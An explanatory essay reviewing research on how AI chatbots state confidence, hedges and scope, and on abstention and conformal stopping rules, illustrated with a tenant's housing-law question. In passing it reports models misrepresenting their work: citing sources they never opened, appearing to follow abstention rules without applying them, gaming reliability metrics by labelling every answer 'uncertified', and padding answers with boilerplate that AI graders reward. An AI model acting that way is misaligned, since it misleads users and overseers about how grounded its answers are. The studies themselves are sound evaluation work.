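Evaluations have adopted part of the proposal. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of 6,000 questions in 42 subjects, cites Kalai and colleagues and scores a wrong guess below abstaining. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, only three models scored above 0 in the original study, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Both measures amount to a target of 50%. The full proposal goes further, because Kalai and colleagues describe the net score as something that prompts could be changed to announce. The *Nature* paper still lists nine of the ten influential benchmarks as giving no credit for "I don't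 know", based on leaderboards checked in mid-2025. The clearest adoption is therefore in separate measures of reliability, which Kalai and colleagues thought would be insufficient.

### Do models follow a target?

Frontier models adjust to a stated confidence target, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and included the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the target rose, with one exception. All four scored above 0 at a target of 0.5. At 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below 0, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Developers have since released stronger models, and a model that knows more of the answers will score higher even if it is no better at judging when to abstain. A fair comparison would need to measure how often the newer models are wrong when they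 answer.

Smaller open models barely respond to the target. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 short questions for the main comparison. At a target of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher target. The prompt's wording accounted for nearly all the change in abstention. A model can therefore abstain often, and appear to comply, without applying the rule.

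Moon also supplied the probability that the model's own answer was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate it. The target still had little effect on the 12 versions. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this exercise, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by only about 3 percentage points.

Training might fix this. Many methods use one fixed penalty for mistakes, which teaches the model only one threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains. With a penalty of 1, for instance, the model learns to answer when its confidence is above 50%, and a developer who wants 90% has to train another model. That paper trains a single model to follow whatever target the prompt contains and reports competitive calibration. Moon's attempt failed at a target the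 model had not seen in training. After training at targets of 50% and 90%, OLMo 3 answered 31% of questions at a target of 50% but only 17% at the more lenient target of 30%. A version that Moon trained at four targets did answer fewer questions as the target rose.

### How wording and measurement change the number

Stated confidence also depends on things unrelated to whether an answer is right. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five small open models answers to trivia questions and had them write only the confidence. Some of the answers were two correct names for the same thing. The models stated confidence 11 points higher for the standard name than for an alternative, but only about 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. In 46% of those correct-wrong pairs, both answers got the same number. When a model had answered a question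 wrongly, it also stated 4 points more confidence in its own mistake than in another model's.

A small change to the prompt can also undo trained caution. Moon's OLMo 3, trained at two targets, answered 1% of questions at a target of 75%. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, the model answered more than 93%.

The measurement of confidence is nearly as sensitive. Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated, and Kim and Kang tested how much the comparison depends on method. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The same answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had asked for an answer and a confidence level.

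Changing the text reversed which measure had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 8 of 20 comparisons, which covered five models and four sets of questions. The change also made token probability better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Most of the effect came from the instructions in the prompt. A larger model with 72 billion parameters also showed the shift.

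A vendor wanting to report good calibration could therefore choose a favourable prompt. Any requirement based on ECE would have to fix the questions, the grading method and the prompt, which should preferably be the one used with real users' questions. A confidence threshold chosen under one prompt may also fail under another, since a threshold of 0.5 would exclude most answers in the bare setting and admit most in the other.

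### Hedges in words

Most chatbot answers contain no percentages and express doubt, if at all, with phrases such as "probably" or "I believe". *MetaFaith* (2025) tries to make these phrases informative by prompting the model. One of its sample prompts assigns probabilities to a list of expressions, including 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.71 for "likely", 0.51 for "about even" and 0.07 for "almost no chance", and instructs the model to choose the one that matches its internal confidence. The list also gives "probably" 0.69 and "we believe" 0.75, a distinction few readers would make without seeing the list.

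*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes how to test whether hedges match internal confidence. Researchers sample the model repeatedly to see how often its answers conflict. A second model then rates each statement's decisiveness, the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. If 12 of the tenant's 20 replies give 60 days, "The notice period is 60 days" is too decisive and "It is probably 60 days" is about right. On the resulting score, 0.5 means hedging has no relation to internal confidence. State-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

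A perfect score would not guarantee that the hedges are calibrated. If the model has learned the wrong rule and gives 30 days in all 20 replies, "The notice period is certainly 30 days" matches its internal confidence exactly. A faithful hedge reflects that confidence, but the tenant also needs the confidence to be low when the answer is wrong.

### Internal confidence affects what models do

Evidence from behaviour suggests that models have some usable sense of their own reliability, although Wachter and colleagues argued that they have none, and these results might seem to support that view. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured how confident Gemma 27B, an open Google model, was in its answers, then gave it the option to abstain on the same kind of question. The measured confidence predicted when it would abstain. Without any instruction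 about a threshold, Gemma tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, though the cutoff was not sharp.

The model also responded when the instructions set a threshold, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. An extra point of confidence offset only about two-thirds of a point of threshold, which made the model somewhat too cautious. Moon cites a more extreme result for GPT-4o, which abstained on 47% of questions when it should have abstained only below 10% confidence. Moon notes that the causal evidence comes from one model, although the evidence that confidence predicts abstention is broader.

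A developer can use a signal inside the model even when the percentage in the text is poor. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, and read the probability of "yes" instead of the reply. Software adjusted these probabilities using answers with known grades, then applied the target. At a target of 50%, this system answered 46% of questions and was right on 71% of those. The models answered only 7% when they were given the line about abstaining and had to apply the rule themselves.

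The system again did poorly on unfamiliar questions. When Moon worked out the adjustment to the probabilities on one quiz and applied it to another on more obscure subjects, the system did worse at a target of 75% than if it had always abstained. To adjust the probabilities for the tenant's chatbot, a developer would need a few hundred graded questions about local housing law, and new ones whenever the model or the prompt changed.

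### Long answers

Almost all of these experiments used short questions with one answer each, but a reply to a real question usually contains several claims. The tenant's answer, for example, makes four statements about notice, including the ten-day limit for contesting it. "Confidence: 90%" at the end could mean that all four statements are probably right, or only that a typical one is.

The chance that every claim in a text is right falls as the text gets longer. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that four claims are all right is 0.95⁴, or 81%. For a research report with 100 claims it is 0.6%, so an accurate confidence figure for the whole report would be close to zero even though most of its claims are right. If mistakes tend to occur together, for example because the model read another city's code, the chance that everything is right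 is higher, and nobody can calculate it from the separate numbers alone. The expected number of mistakes is the sum of each claim's chance of being wrong, here 5 in 100 claims, whether or not the mistakes are related.

A single confidence number suits a result that works or fails as a whole, such as a software patch or the solution to an equation. For advice or a report, a number on each claim is more useful because it shows the reader which statements to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* also defines faithful uncertainty this way, comparing stated and internal confidence separately for each assertion. Doing this well takes a lot of work. To test calibration, someone has to split the answer into claims and grade each one. Estimating internal confidence by sampling means generating the whole answer many times and matching the claims across versions. A hundred claims from one report also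 provide weaker evidence of calibration than a hundred separate questions, since one misread page can make ten of the claims wrong.

A percentage after every sentence would make most answers unpleasant to read. A developer could calculate a confidence level for each claim and display only the low ones, so that the tenant sees "60%" beside the ten-day limit and nothing beside the rest. The developer would then need to publish what an unmarked claim means, such as "at least 95%", which an outside tester could check like any other confidence level.

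## Scope statements

Even a calibrated confidence level can mislead a tenant who lives one street outside Norhaven. The 60-day rule is close to certain inside the city limits, but outside them it is false if the next city requires 30 days. A scope statement gives the limits within which a claim holds. The tenant's answer could need five kinds:

| Kind of scope | In the tenant's answer | Where the answer would fail |
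|---|---|---|
| Place | Inside the city limits | The next city requires 30 days |
| Time | The code as it stood on 1 October 2026 | The council changes the period on 15 October |
| Population | Month-to-month tenants | A tenant has a one-year lease |
| Subject | Notice to end a tenancy | The landlord wants to raise the rent |
| Evidence searched | The housing code, but no court decisions | A court has struck down section 14 |

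Place, time, population and subject limit the claim itself. The evidence searched matters most when an answer depends on not having found something, such as an exception to a rule.

A lower confidence level can't replace a scope statement. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about notice live in Norhaven and the rest live in the next city. "60 days, confidence 70%" is then calibrated, but it leaves all of them in doubt. "60 days inside the Norhaven city limits, confidence 99%" is far more useful, because people know where they live. A hedge such as "probably 60 days" also leaves everyone in doubt.

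Some evaluations already separate scope errors from other errors. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which compares clinical claims with verbatim quotes, uses "scope inflation" for a claim that extends a finding about a subgroup to everyone. It has separate categories for overstating the strength of a finding and for presenting a correlation as a cause.

Readers seem to respond differently to limits and hedges. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people and two chatbots rate research findings on five-point scales. Each finding appeared as a general statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, which ties it to the people studied, or with a hedge such as "might". Ratings of how widely the finding applied were 0.36 points lower for the past tense than for the general statement, and 0.30 points lower for hedges. Credibility ratings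 were 0.14 points lower for hedges but 0.05 points higher for the past tense. These credibility effects are small, and the past tense marks scope only faintly, but the result suggests that limiting a claim need not make it less believable.

### Why a disclaimer is not a scope statement

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in AI answers. In early 2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. It counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

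For questions, the disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, to an average of 0.97% for four models from 2025. For images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% figure looks too low, because the four 2025 models' separate results average about 10%. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images.

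Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers on every medical output. But "I am not a doctor" has the same weakness as New York's blanket notice, because it applies equally to a correct dose and a dangerous one. "This dose is for adults with normal kidney function" is a scope statement, and a parent or a kidney patient can act on it. A model could drop every disclaimer while getting better at stating scope, so the decline in disclaimers doesn't show whether answers now state their limits more or less often.

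### What a system needs to state scope truthfully

Section 14 of a city code may contain the words "60 days" but not the city's name or the date of the last amendment, which appear on the code's title page. A search program that fetches only the best-matching paragraph loses both unless it stores them with the passage. *CrossLex* (2026), a legal benchmark covering China, California and Germany, keeps each rule in a record with its jurisdiction and supporting authorities. A tenant's chatbot would need such records for individual cities. *Place Matters* (2025) specified the location in its legal test questions down to the city because local ordinances can decide the answer.

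Dates are harder to state. Software can record when it fetched a page, but a page fetched today may reproduce the code as it stood in 2023. If the answer comes from the model's weights, the developer can supply the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains no text. That is only the latest possible date, since a model with a 2026 cutoff may have been trained on a 2019 forum post about the rule but not on the 2021 amendment. The weights normally keep no record of the source, so the model can't reliably date the rule.

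The system also needs the user's location. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. Without added instructions, about 24% of answers to English prompts relied on American rules, and 51% of answers to Chinese prompts relied on China's. A Chinese speaker in Germany could easily get the wrong country's law. When the instructions demanded a single answer, these shares rose to 74.5% and 53.3%. Demanding a direct answer can therefore remove comparisons between countries that would have alerted the user.

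The study counted an answer as American whether it openly named the United States or just mentioned a US agency, so the figures don't show how often models left their assumption unstated. The prompts were also shorter and vaguer than most real questions.

Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location or, if the system answers first, stating the assumed scope at the start. In a similar case in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a landlord won't repair the heat. The model answer explains the common steps but asks for the tenant's location and the date of notice before giving a deadline. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of information-seeking, accepts an answer based on US rules if it prominently acknowledges that limit. Asking is safer but slows the conversation. Wang and Suresh did not test whether either approach helps users.

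To state what evidence was searched, the system needs a log, because a list of citations is a poor guide to what the model read. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 research reports from each of two models with web search. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked almost entirely from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 cited about 22 pages per report but opened only 2% of them, so the statement "based on a review of 22 sources" would have been well formed but false. Software can use the log to write a more accurate statement, such as "22 pages found, none opened".

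### Limits that disappear in summaries

Even with the right source in its input, a model may leave out the source's limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

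- **Dropping the quantity or group**, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general.
- **Changing the past tense to the present**, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces".
- **Turning a result into advice**, so that a treatment that worked becomes one that doctors should use.

One study reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people, but omitted the doses, the comparison and the duration.

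Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. The table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. The accuracy request was an instruction to the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| | Plain request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
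| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper's headline range of 26–73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B subtracts the 20% for the originals and includes results from a third prompt, which asked for step-by-step work. Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

Asking for accuracy made every model tested with that request, except Claude, more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about the cause. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

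They also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. This comparison included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but no Claude model. The human writers were specialists writing for specialists, so the gap might have been smaller if the models had been compared with university press offices.

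These rates overstate the number of harmful errors. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" is enough to count, even if the summary keeps the population and the comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original and did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. That is a reasonable standard for a summary, but some of those departures would not mislead anyone.

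### Newer models

In the closest test of newer models, which measures more than scope, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from research reports and used models to search the cited documents for evidence for and against each one. A judge model then scored how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 29% for Luna, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

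One recurring pattern was leaving out the limits of a finding. For example, a report called a type of image model more efficient to run and less prone to overfitting, although the evidence showed advantages only in particular comparisons. Singha Roy and colleagues give no separate rate for such cases. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the problem clearly continued beyond the models of 2025.

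The remedy they tested worked better than the earlier request for accuracy. They gave two of the models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. With the instructions alone, it fell only to 26% and 44%. Search snippets often leave out the limits stated in the full text, so a model that reads only the snippets can't include those limits in its claims.

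### Too narrow, too vague or lost in copying

Any claim can be made true by narrowing its scope far enough. "In the one paragraph this system retrieved, the period was 60 days" can hardly be false, but it doesn't tell the tenant what the landlord must do. A system could narrow its claims in this way to avoid abstaining. A checker therefore has to test whether the claim is true within its scope and whether that scope is as wide as the source allows. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) does both, counting it as an error to present a regional fact as global or to narrow a claim further than its sources require. Peters and Chin-Yee found that at most 8.5% of any model's summaries narrowed a broad conclusion. But those models had no rule encouraging narrow claims, and a scope requirement might make such claims more common.

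Boilerplate is a more immediate risk. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review, then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph. Some were limits that name no setting, such as "the evaluated settings", but statements that the results do not establish something were more common. In paragraphs analysing results, the human-written originals had 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words, compared with 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's revisions and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models added any.

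Two doctoral students checked 60 added qualifications against the full papers, and both judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted. Astra's caution was sometimes useful, since the claims it withdrew outright had usually gone beyond the evidence. But AI reviewers rewarded the padding as well as the useful caution. Deleting the qualifications lowered the overall scores they gave by 0.82 points out of 10, while four human readers found Astra's heavily qualified paragraphs harder to read than its polished ones. The human sample is tiny, but a developer who used an AI grader to reward scope statements could easily train a model to write boilerplate. A scope statement is probably boilerplate if it would fit a different answer unchanged, as "Rules vary by location" would fit almost any legal answer.

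Even a good scope statement can disappear when someone copies or rewrites the text. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives an invented example of a 12% rise in one quarter in the use of digital advisory tools among retail clients in Asia-Pacific. A summary could reduce this to "digital advisory adoption rose 12%", omitting the clients, the region and the quarter.

The best measurements of repeated rewriting concern hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, then repeatedly paraphrase their own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. When models rewrote such findings as news, telling them to preserve meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported cut the share with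 altered certainty from 64% to 42%. Place names and dates may survive better than "may" and "possibly" because they look like facts, but the study didn't test this.

There is little direct evidence on separate scope lines. Most of the research examines limits stated within sentences, and there seems to be no good test of how often a line such as "Scope: month-to-month tenancies inside the city limits" is true or is kept when people copy the text. The tenant could send a friend the first sentence of the answer without the scope line below it. Putting the main limits into the claim should help, as in "In Norhaven, a landlord must give 60 days' notice to end a month-to-month tenancy." A friend in the next city would then at least see that the rule is from another city.

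## Rules for stopping and declining to answer

No scope statement can rescue an answer that has no grounds, so a system also needs rules for when to stop. There are four main kinds of termination condition, and each can go wrong:

| The system stops when | In Norhaven | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches a limit on length or computing | It gives up after 20 searches | The next search would have found the code |
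| It has enough evidence | It finds section 14 | The council has since amended the section |
| It has no adequate evidence | It tells the tenant that it found no current rule | It had the rule and failed to recognise it |
| A person should take over | It refers the tenant to the housing office | The office takes three weeks to reply |

Most systems need a limit whatever other rules they have, because a search for something that doesn't exist would otherwise never end. But reaching the limit doesn't show whether the current draft is right, so they also need a rule for what to do with it. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system with both rules that checks step-by-step reasoning. A checker must accept the starting point and every step. If it rejects one, the system can try a limited number of repairs or new answers. If those fail too, it declines to answer. It never releases a failed answer with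 a low confidence score, on the grounds that a score leaves users to decide how much risk to take.

Stopping rules can also apply before a draft is complete. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites recent methods for calibrating when to stop a reasoning model's thinking or reject an agent's run. In *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want software to adjust the text as the model writes, whenever signals inside the network suggest that its reasoning has become unstable. They acknowledge that these signals vary between models and tasks, and treat them as hypotheses rather than validated diagnostics.

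### Coverage and risk

Declining to answer trades coverage, the share of questions a system answers, against risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions about housing and its confidence is calibrated:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The developer sets a threshold, and the chatbot declines every question below it:

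| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 26% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 2 |
| 80% | 70% | 11% | 12 |
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 36 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% prevents 6 wrong answers and withholds 24 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. A confidence target of 80% implies the same four-to-one ratio of harm to benefit. The number of right answers withheld for each wrong one prevented is this low only because the chatbot, unlike the one that always states 60%, gives lower confidence to the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

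Another constraint is how many declined questions people can handle. At 70% coverage, 30 of the 100 tenants go to the housing office. If the office can take only 10, the developer has to either accept 90% coverage and a risk of 20%, or leave 20 tenants without an answer from anyone.

Risk alone is a poor target, because a system that never answers is never wrong. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that a system can also cheat by answering everything and labeling every answer "uncertified". Such a system has full coverage and no unsupported claims, but none of its answers has a valid certificate (a checkable record of the answer's grounds). The paper therefore reports coverage together with the share of released answers that have a valid certificate and the share that are unsupported.

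### When to stop sampling

A threshold that gave 11% risk on the last 100 questions may do worse on the next 100. Conformal methods use questions with graded answers to choose a threshold with a guarantee about the risk on future questions.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, apply this to the number of answers a system should sample. Their system returns a set of candidates and aims for at least one to be acceptable. If every sample independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of the first seven fail would be 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so seven samples would be enough for a 10% failure target. In practice nobody knows the 30%, and samples from one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes. The system therefore works as follows:

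1. Sample an answer.
2. Discard it if the model gives it too low a probability, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Estimate how likely the set is to contain an acceptable answer. Stop if the estimate is high enough or the sampling limit (20 in the experiments) is reached. If not, sample again.

This procedure has three thresholds, for probability, similarity and stopping. To set them, Quach and colleagues try many combinations on the graded questions. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 10%, and one combination fails on 4 of 100 questions. If its true failure rate were 10%, it would fail on four or fewer only 2.4% of the time, so it passes a statistical test at the 5% level. With five failures, that probability would be 5.8%, and the combination would not pass. The full procedure also corrects for testing many combinations. If none passes,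 the system abstains from the whole task.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of graded questions, at least 90% of future questions will get a set that contains an acceptable answer. This assumes that graded and future questions come independently from the same distribution. In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia, the average failure rate never exceeded the target.

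The guarantee also depends on what "acceptable" means. For news summaries, Quach and colleagues accepted any text whose overlap with a human-written summary passed a cutoff, and a summary can pass while containing a false sentence. A set is more useful to some readers than to others. A radiologist can pick the right report from three candidates, but a tenant who reads "30, 60 or 90 days" still doesn't know when to move.

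### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single answer and delete its least certain claims. A model first splits the answer into claims and scores each one, for example by counting how many of five other sampled answers support it. For every graded question, the method then finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims, which lies just above the highest-scoring false one. With n graded questions and an error target of α, it sorts these thresholds and picks number

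⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold, and the model joins the remaining claims into a new answer.

Suppose a developer has nine graded questions and accepts a 20% chance of error. The formula gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the developer uses the eighth-smallest threshold. If the nine are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, that is 0.70. The tenant's four claims might then fare like this:

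| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord must give 60 days' notice | 0.95 | Kept |
| The notice must be in writing | 0.85 | Kept |
| The city fines landlords who give no notice | 0.60 | Deleted |
| The tenant can contest the notice within ten days | 0.40 | Deleted |

The proof assumes that the tenant's question is exchangeable with the nine graded questions, meaning that any ordering of the ten is equally likely. The threshold that the tenant's question needs is then equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the ten. In eight of those ten positions it is no higher than 0.70, so the chance that every remaining claim is true is at least 80%. This holds for any scoring method, even a random one, but with poor scores the method deletes more true claims. With only nine graded questions, the target error rate can be no lower than 10%, and a 1% target needs at least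 99.

Mohri and Hashimoto graded GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets, before and after their method deleted some of the claims. For short biographies, the method deleted about half of the claims, and the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%. For questions from Google searches, it deleted a quarter of the claims, and the share rose by about 15 points. For mathematics problems, it deleted about a tenth of the steps, and the share rose by a similar amount. In one mathematics solution, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i and got one of the powers wrong. The method deleted that step and the wrong total, leaving a true but unfinished calculation.

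Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. It is an average over questions, so 80% could mean 95% for Norhaven, which has two-thirds of the questions, and 50% for the next city. It is also an average over possible sets of graded questions. In their tests, results varied between calibrations with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a developer who aims for 80% could easily get 71%. The guarantee can also fail when the questions change.

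### When the guarantee stops holding

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested claim deletion on small open models given suitable reference texts. The standard measure counts an empty answer as factual because it contains no false claims, so the researchers also measured how often any text was left and whether it could still answer the question. When the factuality target was strict, the method often deleted so much that the answer became useless.

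They then deliberately violated the assumption that graded and new questions are alike. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and applied the threshold to another model's claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Factuality dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible falsehoods. Adding similar falsehoods to the calibration data could bring factuality back to the target, but it left many more answers empty. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat large models at scoring claims, with less than a hundredth of the computing.

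Even the same model can lose its calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models after calibration, and found that tests run at the calibration settings substantially overstated reliability in use. A developer who lowers precision to save money would have to recalibrate. A change in the law can also invalidate the guarantee, because the sampled answers may all agree on an outdated rule.

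### A gate that combines three signals

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that blocks the whole answer when it seems to lack support. The gate computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. A is the level of agreement among three sampled answers. P is how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of its content words that appear in the supplied text. Hintsanen compared this gate with an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient, and with a combination that withholds the answer if either safeguard calls for it.

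The test used three older OpenAI models and 50 hand-written questions. Ten were answerable from the supplied text. On the other 40 the model should have abstained, because the text lacked the answer or two sources contradicted each other. Some of these prompts also demanded a confident answer. The table gives the share of all 50 questions on which the model gave an answer it should not have given:

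| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Instruction | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The combination also withheld one of the ten answers that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could have given correctly. The instruction caused this, since the gate alone withheld none. With so few questions, the true rate of withheld correct answers could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

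The gate did badly when sources conflicted. It let through an answer on 70% of those questions for both GPT-4o models. Suppose the tenant's search returns an old copy of section 14 that gives 30 days and a new one that gives 60. If the model picks 30 every time, A might be 1, P 0.6 and C 0.5, so S is 0.3 and the answer passes. Agreement and word overlap can't show that the model ignored the other copy.

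Hintsanen concludes that neither safeguard is enough alone, but the 50 questions barely support this. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for the two stronger models and fixed one question for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while using about 22 model calls per question. A more favourable second test gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted any answer as a failure. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction on 62 of them, and the gate raised this to 100. Part of that success follows from the formula, because C is zero without a text, so even three identical answers fail unless P reaches 0.35. An ordinary chatbot with this gate would refuse many questions that it could answer correctly from memory.

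### Jülich's proposal: no verdict without a certificate

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, argues that a chatbot should assert or deny a claim on a serious public question only if it can present a certificate. A certificate is a record of the chatbot's grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Without one, the chatbot must return "Undetermined" and give a reason. The rule covers high-stakes domains, in which an answer can affect public debate, legal status, health, liberty or similar basic interests. Jülich argues that a score, which a gate compares with a threshold, is the wrong basis for a verdict on such questions.

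The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical statement without a construction that proves it. For example, classical logic holds that the claim that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π is either true or false. Brouwer would not assert even that, because nobody has proved either side. Jülich adopts the requirement to show grounds for an assertion but does not change the logic of truth. "Undetermined" describes what the system is entitled to state, and the claim may still be true or false.

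A contract, fixed in advance, sets out which questions the system covers, what counts as evidence, any numerical thresholds, the date of the record and how much computing the system may use. A certificate must then meet three conditions:

- **Checkable:** an auditor can verify the evidence, its source and the assumptions.
- **Adequate:** it applies to this particular case, and people have a route for challenging it. A genuine report about a different oil lease would fail.
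- **Forcing:** under the contract's rules, it settles the claim or its denial.

The output depends on which certificates the system has found:

| Adequate certificate that forces the claim | Adequate certificate that forces its denial | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Assert |
| No | Yes | Deny |
| No | No | Undetermined |
| Yes | Yes | Undetermined |

A system needs a separate certificate to deny a claim; failing to prove the claim is not enough. For example, *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a test of automatically written grading rules, includes a question about vitamin D and mortality on which the evidence was insufficient. An early answer key accepted a confident "No, it does not reduce mortality" as honest. The revised key rejects unjustified certainty in either direction.

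Every "Undetermined" must come with at least one of five reasons. The examples here are from Norhaven:

| Reason | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U-EVIDENCE | Public grounds are missing or insufficient | The search found no text of section 14 |
| U-ADEQUACY | A certificate fails a requirement such as source, scope or fit to the case, or the claim has no breakdown that people could contest | The only copy of the code has no date |
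| U-MODEL | The certified numerical bounds settle neither side | A rule covers rents above $2,000, and the estimate is $1,900 to $2,100 |
| U-COMPUTE | The resources ran out before the system had a verified certificate | The search budget ended halfway through the code |
| U-CONFLICT | Adequate certificates force both sides | Two official copies give different periods |

These reasons are more useful to the tenant than a bare refusal. After U-COMPUTE, asking again with a larger budget may help, but if the reason is U-CONFLICT, the tenant should call the city.

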